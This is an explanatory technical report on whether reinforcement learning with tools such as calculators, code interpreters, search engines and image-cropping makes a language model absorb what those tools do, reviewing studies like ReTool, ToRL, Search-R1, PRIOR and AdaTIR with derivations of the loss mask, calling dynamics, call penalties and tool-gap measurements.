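# Does reinforcement learning with tools make a model absorb what the tools do?

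## What is reinforcement learning through tools, and what would it mean to absorb a tool?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that relies on its weights alone is unreliable at exact arithmetic on long numbers and at questions about events that happened after training stopped. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as calculators, code interpreters, search engines and programs that crop or rotate an image. Lambert points out in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture on how laboratories train models, that the model can only emit tokens. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format (a tool call). Other software finds the request, runs the tool and adds the result (the tool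 output) to the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes the next token.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and an update to the weights makes the text of the better attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning through tools, the model can use tools during its attempts. By the end of such training, a model with a calculator may have had many thousands of correct results in its context. Its weights may have come to do some of what the calculator does. The model may instead have become worse at arithmetic it no longer has to do, or its own arithmetic may be the same as it would have been without the calculator.

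In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first line of reasoning through any tool calls and their outputs to the final answer.

### One rollout on Countdown

In the numbers game Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a language model to play it with a calculator. In one rollout they print, the numbers are 99, 11, 46 and 48 and the target is 44.

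The policy first reasons in text, writing 99 − 48 = 51, then 51 − 46 = 5, then 5 × 11 = 55, which is too high. On its second attempt it writes 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44. It then calls the tool by writing the expression (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) between an opening and a closing tag. At the closing tag, the surrounding software stops the generation, evaluates the expression with ordinary calculator code, and inserts "= 44" into the context between tags of its own. The policy then writes that the answer is correct and gives the expression as its final answer. A checking program awards full reward only if the expression is valid, uses exactly the given numbers and equals 44.

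The policy had already worked out 44 in text when it called the calculator to check the solution. It solved the problem in 4 of 16 attempts, while a policy trained without the calculator failed all 16. Xu and Wang attribute the difference to the calculator's help in telling a valid expression from the many near misses. That may be right in general, but in the rollout they print, the policy had done the hard part before the call.

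Training then uses the rewards to update the policy's weights. Xu and Wang ran eight rollouts on each problem and subtracted from each rollout's reward the average reward of the other seven. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight are right, the difference is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 for a successful rollout and 0 − 2/7 = −2/7 for a failed one. The main term of the update raises the probability of the tokens the policy wrote in rollouts with a positive difference and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A loss mask excludes the tokens the calculator wrote. If all eight rollouts fail, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem about how to solve it.

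### What "end-to-end" covers

The 6/7 in that example applies to the subtraction, the tag that opens the call, the expression inside the call and the final answer, and the call gets no separate grade. Such training is called end-to-end because one reward for the whole rollout trains both the reasoning and the calling. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, it is called an outcome-only reward.

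Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a larger example of an agent trained with tools, in this case a search tool, a text browser and a code tool. Moonshot rewarded a single model for correct solutions, so it learned planning, perception and tool use together. This training accounted for almost all of the model's rise from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions.

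The phrase "end-to-end" can mislead here, because elsewhere in machine learning it often suggests that training adjusts every component between input and output. In this case, training changes only how the policy uses the calculator and leaves the calculator itself unchanged. So if any of the calculator's function reaches the weights, it must do so through text that the policy itself writes.

Reinforcement learning is only one way to get a model to use tools. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into prompting, imitation and learning from reward. In prompting, the developer describes the tools in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and relies on what the model can already do. This is flexible and avoids the expense of training. It doesn't change the model's weights, so they can't absorb anything about the tool.

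Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, does change the weights, by training the model to reproduce example rollouts token by token. Xu and Wang made their examples from existing worked solutions. They inserted a calculator call with the correct value where they found an arithmetic error, and added a confirming call at the end if the solution was already right. A policy trained on these examples copies the placement of the calls, whether or not a call was useful there. The confirming call in the rollout above looks a lot like one of those added checks.

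In practice, models usually learn the format by imitation first, then find out what works through reinforcement learning. After imitation with the calculator, Xu and Wang's policy was right in 35.8% of single attempts on 1,024 fresh Countdown problems. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning raised that to 56.6%, and the best of the four algorithms they tried reached 66.0%. In the 56.6% run, the average number of calls per rollout rose from below one to about one, although the reward took no account of calls.

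### ReTool and ToRL

Two projects from 2025 established the pattern with a code interpreter, which can do anything a calculator can and a good deal more.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with a general-purpose model of 32 billion weights. For the imitation stage, they took written-out mathematical reasoning and replaced the hand calculations with code snippets and the interpreter's results. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Whenever the model finished a block of code, the system paused generation, ran the code in an isolated environment and returned the output, including any error messages.

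The resulting model scored 67.0% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest, after 400 training steps. A version trained by reinforcement learning on text alone scored 40.0% after 1,080 steps. Before reinforcement learning, imitation training with the interpreter available had reached 40.9%. The interpreter and good examples therefore accounted for only part of the gain, and reinforcement learning produced the rest.

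Feng and colleagues also tracked how the use of code changed during training. By the end, nearly 98% of responses contained code, and the code was almost five times as long as at the start and came earlier in the response. Responses became about 40% shorter, going from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The policy also corrected its own failed code, which the imitation data had not explicitly taught it to do. In one rollout, its code crashed because a function was undefined in that scope, and it wrote a corrected version after receiving the error message.

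The shortening is the change most relevant to absorption. Feng and colleagues attribute the initial drop in length to code replacing long written calculations. If so, the work was moving from the policy's text to the interpreter, which is the opposite of absorption. This does not show that the policy lost the ability to do those calculations, just as a person who starts using a spreadsheet writes fewer sums on paper without necessarily forgetting how to do them.

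In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which have only been pretrained. The models specialized in mathematics and had 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained on 28,740 competition questions, with 16 rollouts per question and, by default, at most one code execution per rollout. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% within the first 100 steps, and more of the code ran without errors. An extra penalty for code that failed to run did not improve the results. Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty encouraged code too simple to solve the problem.

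The larger model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 percentage points above the same kind of training without the interpreter. The contest has 30 problems, so the lead is about four problems on a single pass. The ReTool comparison is less noisy because it averages 32 passes. Li and colleagues present the tool use as emerging from reward without explicit instruction. That slightly overstates the case, because their prompt asked the model to combine reasoning with programs, and 40% of responses contained code at the start of training. The model had already learned to write code in pretraining, and reinforcement learning doubled how often it did so.

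The method has since become routine. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it had used reinforcement learning to train its o3 and o4-mini models to use tools and to reason about when to use them. The number of sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which a policy's tool calls run, is a fair measure of the current scale. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sandman* that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of coding agents. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which a single unit of about 160 machines serves roughly 3 million sandboxes a day for training and evaluation combined.

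### What "fusing" a tool into a policy can mean

People who talk of fusing tool use into a policy usually mean that the policy has learned when and how to call the tool. It writes the expression between the right tags, uses code when a calculation would be long, and repairs calls that fail. OpenAI's announcement and the rising curves in ReTool and ToRL are about this kind of learning. Training changes the weights, but the skill the model gains is in operating the tool.

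The policy could instead memorize the tool's documentation. Normally the prompt lists the name and arguments of each available tool. A policy with this list in its weights could write a correct call without seeing it, which saves space in the prompt when there are thousands of tools, but the tool would still have to run the call.

A model can also learn to reproduce the tool's function. It can work out that (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) is 44 without a calculator, or recall a fact that a search engine would have returned. Absorption, the main subject of this report, means that the model comes to compute or recall, without the tool, what the tool used to supply. Researchers often call this "internalization" instead, but the meaning of that word varies. Hu and colleagues use it for learning the syntax and logic of tool calls, in which case the tool still performs its function.

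A model can get better at calling tools without absorbing what they do. Some training sets strongly encourage this. Moonshot AI, for example, deliberately built tasks that a model could not solve, or could solve only with much more effort, unless it used particular tools. Models can also call tools they don't need, and *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) describes current agents as doing so even on simple tasks. The number of calls is therefore weak evidence for or against absorption, since a model that sends 7 + 5 to a calculator may be able to add the numbers itself.

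### Absorption, dependence and the tool gap

Better evidence comes from scoring the same model with the tool available (tool-available accuracy) and with it removed (tool-free accuracy). The tool gap is tool-available accuracy minus tool-free accuracy.

To tell whether training with the tool did any harm, we also need to compare the model with a similar one trained without the tool. Dependence means that the first model does worse without the tool than the second. The invented scores below are for one starting model and several policies that different training runs might produce from it, all tested on the same arithmetic problems.

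| Policy | Tool-available accuracy (%) | Tool-free accuracy (%) | Tool gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Trained without the tool | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| A, trained with the tool | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| B, trained with the tool | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| C, trained with the tool | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| D, trained with the tool | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The baseline is 50, the tool-free accuracy of the policy that never trained with the tool. C falls 30 points below it, so C is dependent on the tool. C is also worse than the starting model. B has a tool gap of 30 points, but without the tool it matches the baseline, so the tool helps B a great deal without making it dependent. D has no gap, but it shows no sign of absorption either. It gets no benefit from the tool, perhaps because it has stopped calling it.

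A scores 20 points above the comparison policy, which makes it the candidate for absorption, but the score alone does not prove it. Training with a calculator might have taught A a better strategy for choosing which numbers to combine, which would raise its tool-free accuracy without improving its arithmetic. A direct test would give A the expressions it used to send to the calculator, with the calculator removed, and count how many values it gets right. C's low score is also ambiguous, because C may no longer be able to do the sums or may keep writing calls that no software executes.

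ReTool's headline scores, 67.0% with the interpreter and 40.0% without, come from two separately trained models, so the 27-point difference is not a tool gap. Measuring the tool gap would require switching off the interpreter for the model that scored 67.0%. That model would count as dependent on the tool if its score then fell below 40.0%.

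## Where does the pressure to absorb a tool, or to keep calling it, come from?

The standard training objective rewards correct answers, whether or not the policy uses a tool to reach them. It does not directly train the policy to reproduce the tool's output. Whether the policy learns to call the tool more or less depends on which approach succeeds more often and on whether the reward penalizes calls.

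### The update for a rollout with tool calls

Write a rollout as a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that follows a prompt $x$. The policy wrote some of these tokens and the tool wrote the others. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the policy wrote token $t$ and 0 if the tool did. The probability of the whole rollout is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t:\,m_t=1} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \prod_k E(o_k \mid c_k)$$

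Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $E(o_k \mid c_k)$ is the probability that the tool returns output $o_k$ for call $c_k$. For a calculator, this probability is 1 for the correct value and 0 for anything else.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward. By a standard identity, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over rollouts, of the reward times the gradient of $\log P(y \mid x)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The tool's terms in that sum don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, which leaves

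$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ A(y) \sum_t m_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

$A(y)$ is the rollout's advantage, its reward minus a baseline: the 6/7 or −2/7 of the Countdown example.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to use a tool without passing a gradient through the tool. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a search engine. They point out that search is not differentiable, so no derivative connects the model's weights to the passages that come back. The policy gradient doesn't need one, because it uses only the final reward and the policy's own probabilities. The factor $m_t$ is the loss mask, which follows from the derivation of the policy gradient.

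The tool's output still matters for training because it is part of the context $y_{<t}$ for everything the policy writes afterwards. In the successful Countdown rollout, the update makes the policy more likely to declare its answer correct once the calculator has returned "= 44", but not more likely to write "= 44" after an expression itself.

The two most common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, also limit how far one update can move the probabilities. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Jin and colleagues apply the mask to that penalty too.

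### What happens without the mask

A programmer could leave the mask out and compute the update over the full text of the rollout. Each tool output would then gain or lose probability according to how the rollout ended, whether or not the output was right, so this would be an unreliable way to teach the policy the tool's function. Suppose the policy sends 99 − 48 to the calculator, gets 51 and then fails the problem. The advantage is −2/7, so the update would make the policy less likely to write 51 after 99 − 48, although 51 is correct. If all eight rollouts opened with that same call and two of them succeeded, the increases and decreases would cancel, since 2 × 6/7 − 6 × 2/7 = 0.

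Two groups have measured how much the mask helps. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model with and without it and tested both on seven question-answering datasets. The model trained with the mask gave exactly the expected answer 43.1% of the time on average, against 34.3% without it, and did better on every dataset. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, made the same comparison with a 3-billion-weight model, using a second language model in place of the search engine during training. Their averages were 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it, with ties on two of the seven datasets. They attribute the difference to unstable training without the mask, since the policy does not control the document tokens.

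The benefit is much larger in the first study, but the two studies differ in model, algorithm and source of documents, so it's hard to say why. Their results are good evidence that the mask helps a policy learn to search. But both groups left the search engine on during testing, so the results don't show whether the policies trained without the mask had memorized some of the documents. Developers can train a model to write tool outputs, but that takes a different objective.

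With the mask in place, the policy's chance to absorb the calculator's work comes from rollouts in which it skips the calculator and works out the sum in writing. If such a rollout succeeds, the update reinforces the written working. How much of this practice the policy gets depends on how often it skips the tool.

### When calling spreads and when it dies out

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a short equation for how that frequency changes under an outcome-only reward. The derivation covers every rollout the policy might produce on one question. $R$ is 1 for a rollout that ends in a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward, which is also its accuracy. In the paper's idealized version of training, the probability $p$ of each rollout changes at the rate $(R - \bar R)\,p$, so right rollouts gain probability and wrong ones lose it.

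Now let $I$ be the share of rollouts that call a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those rollouts and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. Adding up the rates over all tool-calling rollouts gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = IC - I\bar R = I(C - \bar R)$$

The overall accuracy is $\bar R = IC + (1-I)D$. Substituting this gives $C - \bar R = (1-I)(C-D)$, and therefore

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool calling becomes more common if rollouts with a call succeed more often than rollouts without one, and less common if the reverse is true. The factor $I(1-I)$ is largest when half the rollouts call the tool. It approaches zero when nearly all or nearly none do, because there is little to select between. With $I = 0.5$, $C = 0.8$ and $D = 0.6$, the share of rollouts that call the tool grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 per unit of training time.

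In the same idealized dynamics, $C$ grows at the rate $C(1-C)$ and, by the same argument, $D$ grows at the rate $D(1-D)$. So tool-free accuracy improves even while calling spreads. As both accuracies approach 1, the difference between them closes and calling levels off. In the end only correct rollouts remain, and the ratio of those with a call to those without is the same as it was at the start. In the example, 40% of all rollouts were correct with a call and 30% were correct without one, so calling rises only from 50% to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, even though the tool started with a 20-point advantage in accuracy.

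The rule relies on strong idealizations. Hu, Lee and colleagues derive it from an update that raises expected reward while staying close to the current policy, in the limit of very small steps. They say it is not an exact restatement of GRPO. The rule covers a single question and a fixed, finite set of rollouts, all of which the policy can already produce. It uses exact averages, which real training can only estimate from a handful of samples. It also lets each rollout's probability change on its own, but in a neural network all rollouts depend on the same weights, so training on one question changes behavior on others.

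The use of exact averages matters most for absorption. In the idealized dynamics, correct tool-free rollouts gain probability even if the policy never samples one, but in real training the policy learns only from rollouts it samples. If it calls the calculator on every attempt, it gets no training in solving problems without it.

### Adding a price

There is no charge for calls in the *PRIOR* analysis, so the extension that follows is this report's own calculation. Suppose the reward deducts a call price $p$ from every rollout that uses the tool. (If a rollout makes several calls, let $p$ stand for the total.) The average reward of the tool-calling rollouts is then $C - p$, and the same steps lead to

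$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C - p - D)$$

Suppose $I = 0.5$ and $C = 0.8$ again, but the policy is more accurate without the tool, so that $D = 0.75$. With a penalty of 0.1 for calling, the rate is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.75) = −0.0125, and calling declines. Without the penalty, the rate would be +0.0125. The sign changes because the tool raises accuracy by only 5 points, which is less than the 10-point penalty.

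As $C$ and $D$ both approach 1, their difference approaches zero and the last factor approaches $-p$. Any fixed penalty for calling the tool, however small, therefore eventually makes the policy call it less often, provided the policy can learn to answer the question without it. If the question is about last night's election result, $D$ stays near zero and calling remains worthwhile as long as $p$ is less than $C$.

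In the idealized dynamics, a penalty on tool calls makes the policy take the tool-free route more often but doesn't make that route work better, because the penalty does not appear in the equation for $D$. A drop in calls therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model has absorbed the tool. Outside the idealized dynamics, a penalty can help indirectly, since a policy that calls less often samples more tool-free rollouts and so gets more practice at them.

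### The same reward with three different results

*PRIOR* shows how much the number of tool calls can diverge even when calls aren't penalized. Hu, Lee and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model that takes images and text, and gave it one tool that crops and enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python code. They built three sets of 2,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The tool-using examples contained one call each in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set and at least four in the High set. All three sets also included the same 500 examples without tools.

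Each fine-tuned policy then went through the same reinforcement learning, with 32 updates on the same questions in the same order and a reward based only on the outcome. The evaluation used 6,431 questions from five benchmarks that involve charts, mathematics and small visual details.

| Fine-tuning set | Stage | Tool-available accuracy (%) | Tool-free accuracy (%) | Tool gap (points) | Questions with a call (%) |
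|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | before RL | 59.3 | 59.7 | −0.3 | 68 |
| Low | after RL | 67.7 | 67.7 | 0.0 | 75 |
| Medium | before RL | 47.4 | 62.1 | −14.7 | 59 |
| Medium | after RL | 67.7 | 70.6 | −2.9 | 21 |
| High | before RL | 43.5 | 63.5 | −20.1 | 51 |
| High | after RL | 66.2 | 68.9 | −2.7 | 5 |

With tools available, the three policies ended at about 66% to 68%, but they called tools on 75%, 21% and 5% of the questions. The tool gaps before reinforcement learning explain much of this difference in calling. The Medium and High policies had done 15 and 20 points worse with tools than without them, and their calling fell sharply, as the equation predicts when $C$ is below $D$. Tools had made almost no difference to the Low policy, and its calling drifted up. The match is only approximate because the policy chooses when to call, so $C$ and $D$ come from different questions and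 their difference does not equal the tool gap.

In a longer run of 64 updates, the share of questions on which the High policy called tools fell to 0.12%. For a single question, the idealized dynamics could produce such a fall only if almost every rollout with a call had failed at the start. That seems unlikely for a policy that called tools on half the questions and still got 43% right overall. Shared weights probably explain much of the fall, since failed calls on some questions would make the policy less likely to call tools on others.

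Tool-free accuracy rose by 8.0 points for the Low policy, 8.4 for Medium and 5.4 for High. The High policy almost stopped calling the tool but improved the least, while the Low policy improved more and called it more often than before. A fall in calling is therefore a poor guide to progress without the tool. The gains also can't be attributed to absorption, because no comparison policy was trained with the same reinforcement learning but without tools, and practice on the questions may account for all of them.

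Hu, Lee and colleagues think the High policy's calls did harm because its examples contained little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens against 623 in the Low set. To test this, they kept only the High examples with the most reasoning per call, about a quarter of the training text, and repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. After reinforcement learning, accuracy with tools was 69.8%, compared with 66.2% for the full High set. Part of that gain came from the mix of examples, since a random selection with a similar mix reached 68.4%. In a more direct test of whether the reasoning itself matters, they cut out the middle of the reasoning before each call and left the examples otherwise unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%.

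The filtered examples improved the policy's tool use but barely changed its tool-free ability. Tool-free accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 68.9% for the full High set, while the tool gap went from −2.7 to +1.2 points. In the longer training run, tool calling fell from 58% to 3% within 16 updates, then climbed back to 19% by the end. The idealized dynamics can't reverse like this on a single question, because $C$ and $D$ keep their order throughout. The recovery must therefore reflect either differences between questions or the policy learning to make better calls.

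### Rewards that charge for calls

When the reward depends only on the outcome, models often make more tool calls as training goes on, as happened in Search-R1. Several groups have therefore penalized tool calls, partly to save money and partly in the hope that the model will learn to do without the tool.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, start from the assumption that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of calls that leads to a right answer. One version of their method, OTC, scales the reward for a right answer by

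$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of calls and $c$ sets how tolerant the reward is. With $c = 4$, for example, a right answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one and 0.71 with two. Because the factor scales the reward for being right, a wrong answer gains nothing from making few calls. The other version compares $m$ with the smallest number of calls in any right rollout found so far on the same question. That is a sensible estimate of what the question needs, although one lucky guess without the tool could set it to zero.

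Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls at comparable accuracy. They also report that "tool productivity", the number of right answers per call, rose by up to 215.4%. The second figure adds little, because halving the number of calls at the same accuracy doubles productivity.

In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) reran OTC to compare it with their own method and found a larger loss of accuracy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a search tool, with and without OTC's penalty on calls. On questions that require combining several facts, the penalty reduced average calls from 3.16 to 2.06 and accuracy from 45.4% to 41.3%. On questions that usually need one search, calls fell from 1.41 to 1.02 and accuracy hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the penalty discourages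 necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

One remedy is to make some calls free. The reward in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) includes the term

$$-\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}$$

where $n$ is the number of calls, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the charge and the budget $B$ depends on how many calls a reference solution makes. A policy that stays within the budget pays nothing, so the charge creates no pressure to absorb the calls in the reference solution.

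Fang and Sun charge for calls only on easy problems in AdaTIR, their variant of the ReTool recipe. If a rollout makes $N$ calls out of a permitted maximum $N_{\max}$, the deduction is

$$\lambda \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{N_{\max}}\right)$$

With a maximum of four calls, the deduction is 0.38λ for the first call and grows by only 0.08λ for the fourth, so it mostly discourages the model from making a first call. The deduction applies only to right answers, and only if more than 20% of the rollouts on the problem are right. A problem can therefore count as "easy" with only 4 right answers out of 16.

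They found that adding a penalty for tool calls directly to the reward can destabilize training. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a problem are correct and half of them called a tool. With a penalty of 0.1, the rewards are 1 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 0.001, the advantages are still +1 and −1, so training discourages half of the correct answers just as strongly.

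Fang and Sun compute one advantage for accuracy and another for calls, and cap the second in proportion to the first. If some rollouts on a problem are right and others wrong, a right one keeps at least about a tenth of its credit however many calls it made, and can nearly double its credit by making few. If all are right, the pressure against calling shrinks almost to zero, which removes most of the pressure that a fixed penalty would create late in training. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, applying the penalty directly lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 20.0%, and training broke down after about 1,100 steps. The capped version stayed at 26.7%. In *Act Wisely*, Yan (2026) also separates efficiency from accuracy, and reports that calls fell by orders of magnitude while accuracy rose.

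On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, AdaTIR reduced a 7-billion-weight model's calls from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. Both comparisons are with the same training without the penalty on calls. The effect was much smaller with search, where a 3-billion-weight model went from 1.00 to 0.95 searches per question. Fang and Sun suggest this is because the training run was short and because such questions need outside knowledge, which means a low $D$ in the equation.

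Fang and Sun also tested the policies without the tool, using software that rejected every call and returned an instruction to keep reasoning. AdaTIR's policy scored 4.8 points above the baseline on AIME 2024. Fang and Sun conclude that training moved abilities the policy had exercised through the tool into its weights. That may be partly right, but both policies trained with the tool. With no third policy trained without the tool to compare against, the gap could equally mean that the baseline had come to depend on the tool. The baseline may also have used some of its limited response length on rejected calls.

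Fang and Sun's examples from easier problems fit a simpler explanation, that the policy stopped making redundant calls. In one, a candle melts by 2 centimeters an hour for 4 hours. The baseline policy works out in text that the answer is 8, so it can already do the multiplication, but it still calls the interpreter to check. AdaTIR's policy does the same calculation in text and stops. Fang and Sun also sorted the errors on GSM8K, leaving out problems that both policies got wrong. In 91.6% of the errors by AdaTIR's policy, it relied on its own reasoning and could not handle the calculation or logic, compared with 32.8% for the baseline. They take this as a sign of successful internalization, but it could also mean that the policy stopped calling the interpreter in some cases where it still needed to.

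Chen and colleagues avoid a price altogether. For each question, their method samples 16 rollouts with a search tool and 8 without, then picks one right rollout for the policy to imitate. If any tool-free rollout is right, the method picks a right tool-free one at random. If only rollouts with the tool are right, it picks the one with the fewest calls. If none are right, it adds nothing. The total loss, which training minimizes, is

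$$L_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \sum_q \log \pi_\theta(y_q^* \mid q)$$

where $y_q^*$ is the chosen rollout for question $q$ and $\lambda$ is 0.05. On the 4-billion-weight model, this raised accuracy by 1.85 points on average over seven datasets and reduced calls by 18%. The rollouts with necessary calls turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues left those out of the imitation targets, accuracy on the multi-fact questions fell to 43.6%, below the 45.4% of ordinary GRPO.

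This method puts the most direct pressure on tool-free ability of these methods, because it trains the policy to repeat its own tool-free successes. It can only reinforce answers that the policy already finds at least once in eight attempts, so it makes existing knowledge more dependable but cannot supply a fact the policy lacks. Chen and colleagues report a sign of internalization in a 7-billion-parameter model. Between the first 40 training steps and steps 201 to 240, the share of questions it answered correctly both with and without the tool rose by 4.2 percentage points. But the share it answered correctly only without the tool fell, so the net gain in questions it could answer without the tool was smaller than 4.2 points. Some questions that it could at first answer only without the tool probably joined the group it could answer both ways because the policy got better at using search.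 Training without the extra loss might also have produced some of the net gain.

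## Does a model trained with a tool get better at working without it?

A model trained with a tool usually gets better at working without it, but training without the tool would probably have produced most of the improvement. *PRIOR* reports tool-free gains but doesn't compare them with those of a policy trained without tools. Other groups have run that comparison.

A rise in accuracy with the tool available is even harder to interpret. The policy may be calling the tool at better moments and using the results better. It may have improved at the task itself, which would help with or without a tool. Or the tool may have lowered accuracy at first, because the policy made bad calls or was distracted by the extra instructions in the prompt, and training may mostly have removed that harm.

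### Two tests at every checkpoint

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for a crop-and-zoom tool, which takes the coordinates of a rectangle in an image and returns that part enlarged. They saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at regular points in training and tested each copy twice on the same questions. In the tool-free test, the prompt does not mention the tool. In the tool-available test, the prompt includes a description of the tool (its schema), and the software runs any calls the model makes.

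Let $A_w(t)$ be the tool-available accuracy at step $t$, $A_{wo}(t)$ the tool-free accuracy, and $G(t)$ the tool gap between them. Ma and colleagues use the word "drift" for a change since the start of training. From the definition of the gap,

$$\underbrace{A_w(t) - A_w(0)}_{\text{tool-available drift}} = \underbrace{A_{wo}(t) - A_{wo}(0)}_{\text{tool-free drift}} + \underbrace{G(t) - G(0)}_{\text{tool-induced drift}}$$

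This is bookkeeping, so it holds whatever happened in training. It leaves open why the tool-free accuracy changed.

The tool gap equals two gains minus two harms. The call gain is the share of questions that a checkpoint gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it. The schema gain is the share that it gets wrong without the tool but right when the tool is available but not called. The call harm and the schema harm are the shares that it gets right without the tool but wrong when the tool is available, with and without a call respectively.

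The numbers below are invented, for a test of 100 questions.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 70 |
| Call gain | +5 | +3 |
| Schema gain | +2 | +1 |
| Call harm | −3 | −1 |
| Schema harm | −1 | 0 |
| Tool gap | +3 | +3 |
| Right with the tool available | 63 | 73 |

Accuracy rises by 10 points both with the tool and without it, so the tool-induced drift is zero. The tool now makes one answer wrong instead of four and corrects four instead of seven, but its net benefit is still three answers.

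Rescues could have fallen without the policy getting worse at using the tool. To check, Ma and colleagues split each term into three factors. For call gain, these are the share of questions the model fails without the tool, how often it calls the tool on those questions, and how often such a call leads to a right answer. Suppose the model calls the tool on half of its failures at both checkpoints. Call gain is then 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05 early on and 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.03 later. Part of the decline comes from having fewer failures left to rescue, and the remaining ones are probably harder.

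### What improved in crop-and-zoom training

The experiment used two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. Only Qwen3-VL had trained with a crop-and-zoom tool before its release. Ma and colleagues trained both models for 1,600 updates on about 15,000 questions about images, with a reward based only on the outcome. They tested each model before training and after every 80 updates, for a total of 21 checkpoints per model. The tests used six benchmarks, made up mostly of questions about small details in large images.

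| Model | Stage | Tool-available accuracy (%) | Tool-free accuracy (%) | Tool gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL | start | 41.9 | 48.4 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | end | 65.4 | 63.4 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | start | 61.2 | 53.0 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | end | 74.2 | 69.3 | +4.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL gained 23.4 points with the tool and 15.0 without it, so its tool-induced drift is 8.4 points. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool (16.3 points) than with it (13.0), so its tool-induced drift is −3.3.

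To summarize the whole run and not just its endpoints, Ma and colleagues add up the absolute size of each drift over the course of training, after scaling the benchmarks to a common range. They then compute

$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\int |\text{tool-induced drift}|\,dt}{\int |\text{tool-free drift}|\,dt + \int |\text{tool-induced drift}|\,dt}$$

Tool-induced drift makes up 0.30 of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so about 70% and 78% of the change appears with the tool removed. These are shares of total movement, which isn't quite the same as shares of the gain, because Qwen3-VL's tool-induced drift was negative but its size still counts toward the 0.22. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL runs from 0.20 to 0.41, so the tool-free share could be as low as 59%, which is still more than half.

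Much of the remaining effect came from tool calls doing less harm. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer without it, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time at the start and 4.4% at the end. For Qwen3-VL the figure fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. The models improved much less at using the tool on questions they failed without it. On those questions, the share of calls that led to a right answer rose from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and fell from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL. Since the remaining failures get harder as a model improves, Ma and colleagues also followed the questions that each model had failed at the start. The success rate of calls on those questions rose substantially overall, but it barely changed on the ones the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

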